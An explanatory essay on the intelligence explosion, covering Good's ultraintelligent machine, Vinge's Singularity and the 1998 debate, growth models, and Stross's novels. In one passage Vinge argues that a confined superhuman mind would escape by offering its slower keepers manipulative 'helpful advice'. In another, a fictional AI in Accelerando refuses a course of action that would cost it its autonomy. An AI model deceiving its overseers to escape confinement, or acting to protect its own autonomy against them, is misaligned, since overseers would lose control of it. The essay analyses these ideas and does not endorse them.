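# The intelligence explosion and the superintelligence of Vinge and Stross: what the scenario assumes and what critics dispute

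## What the scenario claims

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each artificial intelligence (AI) system helps build a more capable successor, so that progress speeds up sharply. In the usual version, researchers build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and each step takes less time than the last. Within years, or perhaps days, the process produces a machine so much more intelligent than people that they can neither compete with it nor predict what it will do.

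The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism of an intelligence explosion in 1965, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the event the "Singularity", and the novelist Charles Stross built *Accelerando* (2005) around it. "Vingean-Strossian" is a label, though not an established technical term, for the scenario the two writers' fiction shares, in which runaway growth in machine intelligence ends in minds no human character can follow. Neither writer tries to portray such a mind from within. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, Stross's characters watch from outside, while Vinge's skip over the event in suspended time.

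### The basic terms

Definitions of an intelligence explosion agree that AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI, but they differ on how much acceleration counts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI speeding up AI research so much that years of advances happen in months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as each AI building the next "faster and better than the last time", with capabilities growing exponentially. A process could meet one definition without meeting the other, since exponential growth may be slow and a short burst could fit years of progress into months without being exponential.

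In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills (quoted by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala in *Superintelligence*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry). Sources differ on how much smarter it would be. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), suggests that it would exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, compares it with large organisations of people rather than with individuals.

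In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. Speed alone may not turn the first into the second. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of doggy living, would ever arrive at a human insight. Even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Arbital's *Superintelligent* entry gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which a superintelligence would play perfectly but still could not win against a careful human within the rules.

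The mechanism behind the explosion is recursive self-improvement, meaning improvement that also raises the ability to make further improvements. A translation program that learns to translate better has improved, but it has improved recursively only if it has also become better at producing the next improvement, in itself or in a successor. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

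*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive self-improvement can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, as well as through one machine rewriting its own code. A larger share of AI labour in such an organisation does not prove that the loop has closed, since the extra labour might not improve the general ability to do research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord also applies the term to cases where humans do almost all of the work and to cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In that sense, recursive self-improvement is already fairly common, and an intelligence explosion is only one possible result.

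Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (David Thorstad, 2024) summarises Bostrom's scheme, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days and a moderate one lasts months or years.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

"Singularity" causes the most confusion of these terms because writers use it for three different ideas. Yudkowsky distinguished them in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

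One idea is that technology accelerates steadily because people use tools to make better tools, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, progress follows smooth curves that forecasters can use to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Neither version requires a machine to design its own successor.

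Another, the one Vinge meant, is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Yudkowsky explains that to predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess at its level. By the same reasoning, nobody can predict what a much smarter mind will do with the world. This would be true even if such a mind developed slowly, or if it were a human brain with computer parts.

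I. J. Good proposed the feedback loop of self-improvement, and Yudkowsky holds this view too. Intelligence produces technology, and once technology can improve intelligence, the improved intelligence can produce better technology. This view concerns the cause of the acceleration, so someone could expect the loop to run and still think we can say a good deal about where it leads.

The three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster might extend today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If prediction fails once such AI arrives, the forecast is worthless. If the feedback loop takes hold, progress will be much faster than forecast, because the chips' designers will no longer think at human speed. Vinge used all three ideas in a single essay. He dated the Singularity from the steady trend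 in hardware progress, explained it by machines that create more intelligent machines, and placed it at the point where "our models must be discarded".

Later writers still use "singularity" inconsistently. Chalmers reserves the word for Good's loop, whether or not anything goes to infinity. Genewein and colleagues observe that people now use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid takeoff, even one with no singularity in the mathematical sense.

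### Kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, exponential growth adds the same percentage, and super-exponential growth adds a percentage that keeps rising. In the mathematical sense, growth has a finite-time singularity when the quantity would pass every finite level before some fixed date. In the table, four quantities start at 1 and each reaches 2 after two years.

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential, no singularity | Finite-time singularity |
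|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | no finite value |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | no finite value |

The exponential quantity doubles every two years. The super-exponential one doubles in the first two years, quadruples in the next two, then grows eightfold, then sixteenfold, but it stays finite at every date. The last column follows an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985 and that Ord retells, in which AI systems do the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed makes the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit within that time.

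In Solomonoff's example, the machines become faster but not more intelligent. Chalmers therefore separates a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion and notes that either could happen without the other. Both could also happen together. If every two years of a machine's own working time produced a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four calendar years.

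Thorstad calculates how long intelligence would take to grow a thousandfold at different rates. It would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. In a model of Bostrom's with a finite-time singularity, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

Hardly anyone expects growth to reach infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. Such a model may still fit part of the growth better than an exponential would, before some limit takes over. Thorstad gives world population as an example of a curve that stopped fitting. Population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model had it reaching infinity in 2026, but projections now show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

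The kind of growth can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess players. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord finds no agreement on which kind of scale is natural for intelligence.

### The seven assumptions

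The full scenario combines seven assumptions. They concern quite different matters, from the nature of intelligence to the supply of computer chips.

1. Intelligence is a general quantity that can rise far above the human level. There has to be something that humans and machines both have, in amounts that one can compare. Chalmers adopts this openly as a simplification. One candidate is the definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, use: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

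2. Building minds is among the tasks that intelligence improves. Good's reasoning turns on this, since he counted the design of machines as one more intellectual activity. The work need not resemble that of a present-day laboratory. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* allows for systems that plan and program their improvements directly, or that improve their own hardware.

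3. Gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next. Yudkowsky, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement must trigger on average more than one further improvement of similar size. With an average of 1.1, the fiftieth round brings over a hundred times as much as the first. With 0.9, it brings about half a percent as much. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold where the added research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress, which could happen at a high level of intelligence or a low one.

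4. Each round gets shorter. Vinge wrote of new minds arriving "on a still-shorter time scale". This is a separate matter from the size of the gains, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists the time between generations as a condition of its own for sustained acceleration. A machine could be excellent at designing successors and still have to wait months for each one to finish training.

5. Compute, data and experiments do not hold the process back. Compute is the computing power available for training AI systems, running them and testing ideas. How much one must assume depends on the kind of explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software explosion, which better programs alone could drive, from one that also needs better chip designs and from a "full-stack" explosion that needs improved chip production as well. The software version asks for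 no new factories, but its researchers must get by on roughly the chips they have.

6. Intelligence converts into power over the world. Everitt and colleagues reason that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the much more intelligent one will typically get its way. In the scenario this holds for factories, armies and scientific discovery as it does for chess.

7. The result is beyond human understanding. The standard analogy is that such a mind would stand to us as we stand to insects. Hal Finney, writing to the Extropians email list (1998), a futurist discussion group, drew out what follows if one accepts it: our attempts to analyse a posthuman mind would be as hopeless as an insect's attempts to understand human society.

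One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level, but he disputes the claimed growth. Although Kurzweil expected growth faster than exponential, in an exchange that Ord cites he thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Chan and colleagues take an explosion in AI research seriously enough to call for urgent policy, but they accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for special materials and comply with regulation.

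The assumptions support different parts of the scenario. Someone who believes that people could understand a superintelligence has to reject Vinge's horizon but can still accept all of Good's explosion. If the rounds of improvement stay the same length, there is no finite-time singularity, but Ord shows that growth could still be super-exponential if the gains per round increased fast enough. Doubt about whether intelligence is a general quantity affects more of the argument, because without some common measure it is unclear what "far above the human level" means. A defender would then have to restate the argument in terms of particular abilities.

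Much of what worries people about the scenario could happen even if only part of it came true. Ord imagines AI that makes AI research ten times as fast, with no further speedup. The curve of progress would keep the same shape, but each calendar year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

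## Good's ultraintelligent machine and Vinge's Singularity, 1965 to 1998

Writers imagined machines overtaking people long before anyone proposed a mechanism. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) foretold the ascendancy of machines, according to the SF Encyclopedia, and Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) alludes to Butler with its "Butlerian Jihad", a past upheaval that led to a galaxy-wide ban on AI. By the 1950s engineers were taking the idea seriously. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued that people, who for over a century had used machines far stronger than their own muscles, could now start building machines that surpassed their brains in the same way.

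The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann*, an obituary by his fellow mathematician Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The conversation takes up one sentence of a long memoir. Ulam gave no date for it and summarised it without quoting von Neumann, so the word may have been his own. Ulam (1957) had told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he wrote the first draft in haste to meet a deadline.

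The conversation Ulam recalled was about technology in general, and his sentence does not mention machines that design machines. Vernor Vinge drew the same distinction in a 2001 interview with *Locus* magazine. He agreed with von Neumann that the situation would become unknowable, but thought the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than humans.

### Good's argument

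I. J. Good supplied the mechanism for the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of the paper is about how a brain might store meanings. The argument that made it famous takes only a few sentences and goes as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
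2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

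The third step almost follows from the definition. If people can design the first ultraintelligent machine, and the machine is better than people at design, it should be able to improve on their work. The argument has one gap. Good compared the machine with "any man", a single person, but he expected the first machine to be an enormously expensive project. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still fall short of what thousands of them achieve together.

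Most of the difficulty lies between the third step and the fourth, where Good moves from "could" to "would" and from one better machine to an explosion. He says the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on the size of the gains. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine produces a better one forever, yet none is more than 22% better than the first. The explosion also depends on how long it would take to design, build and teach each machine, which Good did not say. He gave no rate of growth. Ray Solomonoff's example with shrinking doubling times came twenty years later.

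Good considered whether the machine would cooperate. He recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Good gave no evidence for this guess in 1965, though it matters a good deal to the argument because it implies that engineers who reached the human level could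 easily go beyond it.

Good had given a little more detail three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton "and better" for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

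Good used "unquestionably" in this version too, but for a weaker conclusion, "an explosive development in science", by which he meant progress far faster than any science had ever known. He thought machines might hit a ceiling and be fast and useful but uninspired by the standards of gifted people, in which case he placed his hopes in specially bred human geniuses. He thought it only "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist. In a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can, although he found other explanations of the limits on human intelligence more acceptable. In another note he passed on a colleague's warning that experiments with small artificial neural networks might mislead researchers about large ones. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even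 a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

Later critics raised much the same doubts. Good was a Bayesian statistician who distrusted certainty, so it is odd that he dropped the ceiling from the 1965 argument and kept the word "unquestionably". According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, so that new evidence could change his mind.

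Good thought that the survival of humanity depended on building the machine early. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. In the 1962 essay he proposed, as a safeguard, that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to connect to each other.

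Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that one would exist before the end of the century. He was closer on the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network, trained by positive and negative reinforcement "in much the same manner as a child learns". He also thought tiny radio transmitters might link its neurons.

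### How Vinge's fiction avoids the superior mind

Good said that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. But novelists who write about his idea face a practical problem, because they cannot write convincing thoughts for a character far more intelligent than themselves. Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), published the year after Good's paper, gets around this by giving the enhanced mind to its hero, a chimpanzee linked to a computer. The SF Encyclopedia lists this among several ways to avoid portraying a superior intellect directly, along with the use of mentally disabled characters in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) and Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* (1959).

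Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, as he told *Locus*. In January 1983 he wrote a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He predicted in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought the prospect already haunted his fellow writers, who now had to include a nuclear war to hold back progress if they wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead.

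*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the problem without a war. Its characters spend a vast stretch of time suspended in stasis fields. The novel implies that the rest of humanity meanwhile goes through the Singularity and vanishes. When the characters emerge, they know no more about what happened than the reader does.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the 1992 novel that, according to Strange Horizons, won Vinge his first Hugo award, the galaxy is divided into zones that limit how intelligent a mind can be. Godlike intelligences live in the outer regions, while characters on a human scale can have their adventures elsewhere. In the "Slow Zone", as Vinge described it in 1998, technical progress stops after a few hundred years and people remember our own time as the "era of failed dreams". He said the zones let him try out different possibilities, and suggested that they might be the work of an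 intelligence so great that people would mistake it for a force of nature.

These devices work as storytelling, and they show how strongly Vinge believed that superior minds would be incomprehensible. To write about people in the far future, he had to either remove everyone who might have become superhuman or invent a law of physics that prevented it. But the novels assume that such minds would be incomprehensible, so they are not evidence for it.

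### The 1993 essay

Vinge made the full case in an essay for a NASA symposium in March 1993, and a slightly changed version appeared that winter in *Whole Earth Review*. In Good's 1965 argument, the explosion starts with a machine. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
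- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Having several routes made Vinge more confident that one would succeed. But they are less independent than they look, because the first three would all be set back if computer hardware stopped improving.

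His argument that progress would then speed up rests on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests each new design on living animals, and animals rarely adapt faster than natural selection works. People can ask "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran this kind of mental simulation much faster would therefore be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals. It could also work on the next, still more intelligent machine, which would arrive even sooner.

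The comparison works well for problems that a mind can solve by thinking, but less well when the thinker doesn't know enough about the world to simulate it accurately, because then somebody has to do an experiment and wait. The philosopher Max More raised this objection in the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea. He argued that a very fast mind would still need experimental results and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The economist Robin Hanson objected that easy improvements run out. Vinge still thought the transition would be extremely fast, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

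Vinge's claim that nobody could stop the process depends on competition. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge wrote that this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He made a similar argument against safety rules built into the machine. Rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than an unrestricted machine, which competitors would prefer.

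Competition explains why one country or company would find it hard to stop alone, but rivals might still be able to agree to stop together, particularly if each came to believe that the winner would lose control of its own machine. Vinge's claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" also depends on whether it can happen. He allowed that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, which would put the computers of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case there might never be a Singularity. Five years later, he replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the Singularity both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge said he felt strong sympathy with this view, but noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

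Vinge doubted that confining the machine would work. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman devices so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner, who, though no cleverer than an ordinary person, would have plenty of time to think up "helpful advice" that would also lead to freedom.

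As an alternative, Vinge proposed making people more intelligent, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this was very likely easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in the human brain, and building on a working mind should be simpler than first working out what a mind is. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His proposals were mostly modest: teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, office networks that made a group more effective than its members, and better use of the Internet. He also considered links to the brain. Even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed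 electrodes.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be safe, but he admitted that it might not be. It could create "a rather sinister elite", and people bring instincts that evolved for fighting to any competition. A mind built from scratch might be kinder. Even the best outcome troubled him, because a person who lived for thousands of years would either fail to grow and end up like a repeating loop of tape, or keep growing until they had little in common with the person who had wanted to live so long.

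### The forecast for 2005 to 2030

Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year forecast for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

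Vinge's thirty-year forecast was too early, but his outer date, four years away as of December 2026, could still prove right. AI systems now outperform specialists at many kinds of intellectual work and do a growing share of AI research. People still direct that research, however, and the human era, which Vinge expected to end "shortly after" the breakthrough, has not ended.

In 1998 Vinge also said what signs to watch for. If programmers kept engineering software step by step, he would bet that large systems would keep failing under their own complexity and that no Singularity would follow. If the most powerful systems came to depend on unpredictable, biological methods, and in ten or fifteen years were best described in animal terms, he thought the Singularity was likely. The second sign has appeared, somewhat later than he expected. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which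 developers train on data rather than program line by line. This supports his view of how AI would develop, but it is much weaker evidence that an explosion will follow.

He never treated the event as certain. On the Extropians email list in September 1998 he ranked the outcomes in order of likelihood, and put "no Singularity", because of unmanageable software, second only to a very sudden takeoff. In 2007 he gave a whole talk on the subject, which Vinge lists as *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

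### Whether anyone can predict what comes after

Critics in the 1998 debate objected most to Vinge's claim of unknowability. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity tended to wander, and that he wanted one that examined the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the Extropians list in September. Vinge was struck by how the criticism had changed. Most doubters used to deny that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind, but most now accepted that possibility and disputed that the machine would be unknowable.

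Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, pointed out that the claim is a strong one, because it means that we cannot know what the world will be like after the Singularity, not just that we don't know today. If the claim is true, nobody has any reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody can tell what any present action will lead to. Anyone who predicts that superintelligence will kill us all, or that it will cure every disease, also cannot consistently hold that prediction is impossible.

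In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote of "an opaque wall across the future" but then described a good deal of what would come after the Singularity. He could reasonably list human extinction as one possibility, since that didn't require him to predict it. But he also stated flatly that the world after the Singularity "will involve extremely high-bandwidth networking", and he named the copying and merging of parts of the self as an essential feature of it.

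Several of the commentators tried to show how much we can know about a superior mind without understanding it from within. The physicist Michael Nielsen began with limits that would apply to any mind, including a superintelligence. Relativity appears to rule out signals faster than light, quantum mechanics rules out a device that copies unknown quantum states, and computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient solution. Vinge had once suggested that any goal a human could state would be achievable after the Singularity, provided its success could be measured. He granted that Nielsen had found good counterexamples.

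Hanson attacked the analogy behind unknowability, that we would understand posthuman minds no better than a goldfish understands us. In his view, the goldfish fails because it cannot think abstractly at all. People can, and they also have a general language and several sciences of the mind, so he argued that a more capable mind could explain itself to us, at least in outline. Many people working together can also understand and run systems too complex for any one of them. On this account, people differ from animals in kind, but superintelligence may differ from people only in degree. Vinge suspected that superintelligence would also differ from us in kind, but said he had no "killer argument" for it.

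Hal Finney had compared people facing superintelligences to insects facing humans, and on reflection he thought the comparison supported the opposite of the usual conclusion. Insects do not understand human society, but they cope well with humans in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly flies away from any large animal, which helps it escape the ones that are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived among humans. Finney thought people might likewise work out some simple facts about how superintelligences behave without being able to follow their thoughts.

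Finney thought that reasoning from selection might yield facts of this kind. If many minds differ from one another, copy themselves and compete for resources, the ones best at gathering resources and copying themselves will become the most common over time, whatever else they think about. One can know this without being able to understand any of them, much as a biologist can expect bacteria to become resistant to a drug without knowing which mutation will cause it.

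Selection needs competitors, though, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be any. If a single superintelligence gained control of everything, nothing would eliminate its odder habits. He suggested looking instead at what its makers had built it to value, since it would have great power to arrange the world accordingly. This approach can predict the outcome only if one knows those values and the makers did not blunder. Even then, he conceded, it might be very hard to calculate which arrangement of the world would satisfy the values best. Such general principles narrow the range of possible futures, but they are not enough to predict whether people would be alive in the one that happens.

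Vinge conceded that the word "singularity" gave the false impression that something would become infinite, which he had never meant, and said this was probably the word's greatest weakness. He confidently defended only the milder claim that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible. The conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, with a vast unconscious organisation beneath it that supplied extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine such a creature fairly well, because much of their own thinking is unconscious too.

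Hanson had also complained that some of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried to think about what came after the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was slow.

The mild version is a much weaker claim and has far fewer opponents. Hanson observed during the discussion that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI may well appear sometime in the next billion years, and that its world is hard to envision. The radical part of Vinge's idea was that such minds would appear within a few decades and then transform themselves within a few years. When Vinge restated his position for the list, he left the speed of the takeoff open. Hanson gave up trying to define the concept and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes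 would come with superhuman minds.

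## Stross's novels and the novelists' own doubts, 2001 to 2011

Vinge kept superhuman minds out of his novels by skipping the Singularity or confining it. Charles Stross, a British writer who had worked as a pharmacist and then as a programmer in internet start-ups, eventually tried to depict the Singularity from beginning to end. A review on the website Fourmilab calls this daunting, since science fiction depends on extrapolation. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles* entry, Vinge's idea shaped Stross's career more than anything else.

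### *Singularity Sky*

Stross's first published novel, *Singularity Sky* (2003), still avoids depicting the Singularity directly. It happens in the late twenty-first century, before the story opens, and produces a superintelligence called the Eschaton. According to Strange Horizons, the Singularity came so fast that people did not notice it happening. Stross admitted in an online interview, *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Lebkowsky, 2003), that the Eschaton was partly a "tap-dance" around Vinge's Singularity, which was an obstacle for anyone writing adventures in space. He also needed the Eschaton to forbid time travel, because under relativity a ship that can travel faster than light can also reach its own past.

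The novel depends most on the assumption that intelligence converts into power, since the Eschaton "essentially rules the universe", as Publishers Weekly's *SINGULARITY SKY* review puts it. But it needs only a mild version of the assumption that such a mind is beyond human understanding. A repressive state called the New Republic plans a military expedition that involves time travel, which Glenn (2021), in *Best 2003 Adventures (3)*, notes is certain to provoke the Eschaton. One can predict that without following the Eschaton's thoughts. In the 1998 debate, Hal Finney thought people might learn simple facts of this kind about superintelligences.

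The expedition is a response to the Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, which run as software. The Festival arrives at a backward colony and floods it with "cornucopia machines", which can make almost anything, in exchange for information and entertainment such as folktales. Black Gate's *You Will Know—Singularity! Singularity Sky by Charles Stross* compares the machine to a genie that grants wishes. The colony receives the products of someone else's intelligence explosion all at once, and its economy collapses because nothing is scarce any more. The plot assumes that a clever enough design removes every delay between an idea and a finished object, including the time normally needed to find materials and build factories.

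### *Accelerando*

Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) depicts the event itself. The book joins nine stories that *Asimov's Science Fiction* published between June 2001 and December 2004. It has three parts, "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity", each with three chapters, and about a decade passes between chapters. The first chapters follow Manfred Macx, who thinks up business ideas and gives them away, and later ones follow his daughter Amber. News bulletins between the scenes describe what is happening to everyone else. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reprints most of these bulletins.

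The bulletins in *Accelerando* measure progress in MIPS per gram, the number of million instructions per second that the solar system's computers and brains can carry out for each gram of its matter. In the second decade of the century, each day's new microprocessors add as much processing power as each day's babies. Just before the third decade, the number of processors per person doubles every fourteen months. In the fourth, the number of processors doubles every twenty million seconds, or under eight months, and the figure passes 1 MIPS per gram. It then stalls at around 1,000 because nearly all the planets' matter is out of reach below their crusts, and it rises again only when somebody starts dismantling the planets. A later bulletin places the growth on the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Growth is therefore super-exponential for a while, since the doubling time shrinks, but it never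 approaches a finite-time singularity.

In *Accelerando*, more hardware also produces much of the gain in intelligence that Good expected from better design. No character in the book builds a first ultraintelligent machine that goes on to build a better one. A commenter on the LessWrong post contrasts this with Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where superintelligence arises as soon as some kind of algorithm runs. In *Accelerando*, abundant computing power takes a whole society beyond human comprehension. The book therefore assumes that intelligence is a general quantity and that enough hardware will produce more of it.

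The change starts with software that acts for itself. In the first chapter, Macx takes a telephone call from an AI that belongs to a successor of the KGB and wants to defect. It taught itself English by running a billion-node neural network on *Teletubbies* and *Sesame Street*, and it worries that this infringed copyright. Macx suggests that it publish a copy of itself so that nobody can delete it, but it refuses because it would lose its autonomy. In the same day's news, the divisions of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their legal work and are creating and swapping subsidiaries so fast that each has vanished before a tax demand can reach it. By the sixth decade, self-aware corporations have displaced humanity. These corporations literally think, unlike the existing companies that some writers call superhuman minds. They turn intelligence into power through contracts and ownership, so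 the plot assumes that courts would keep enforcing agreements no person had read. The refugees who later settle on Saturn have learned from this, and forming a limited liability company is illegal there.

A consortium of energy brokers then breaks up Mercury, and Venus, Mars and the Moon follow. Their matter becomes "computronium", which does nothing but compute, in swarms of tiny machines that circle the sun in nested shells. This is an extreme version of the assumption that compute does not hold the process back, since minds that run short of computers can make more out of a planet. For the plot, Stross assumes that machines can copy themselves in space without getting out of control for long. He does account for the energy required. Even with the sun's entire output, getting Jupiter's mass moving at orbital speed would take centuries, so the gas giants take far longer to dismantle than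 the rocky planets.

Meanwhile a set of allocation algorithms known as Economics 2.0 makes capitalism obsolete. Nobody can properly take part in it without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". People on Saturn get free food, housing and monster trucks, and are richer than anyone alive today, but compared with their neighbours they live in a poor backwater. Most have no skill that anyone would pay for, and a guide for new arrivals lists signing a contract with an Economics 2.0 entity among the stupid things to avoid. The idea combines two assumptions, that intelligence brings power and that humans cannot understand its results. It also assumes that minds this productive would gain nothing from hiring people, even at low wages, and that no human institution could keep a share of the wealth.

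Uploading runs through the whole book, beginning with lobsters that researchers in San Diego copy one neuron at a time. Amber later sends a starship the size of a drinks can to a nearby brown dwarf with some tens of uploaded people aboard, because sending human bodies would take far too much energy. One version of Amber travels on it and another stays near Jupiter. Uploads also run at different speeds, so that by the 2050s some have lived through hundreds of thousands of subjective years. Running faster can shorten each round of improvement, since a faster mind gets more done in a calendar year, but this is closer to what Chalmers calls a speed explosion than to an intelligence explosion. The plot also assumes that a copy of the brain's wiring is a copy of the person, an assumption Good's argument doesn't need because it doesn't depend on uploading.

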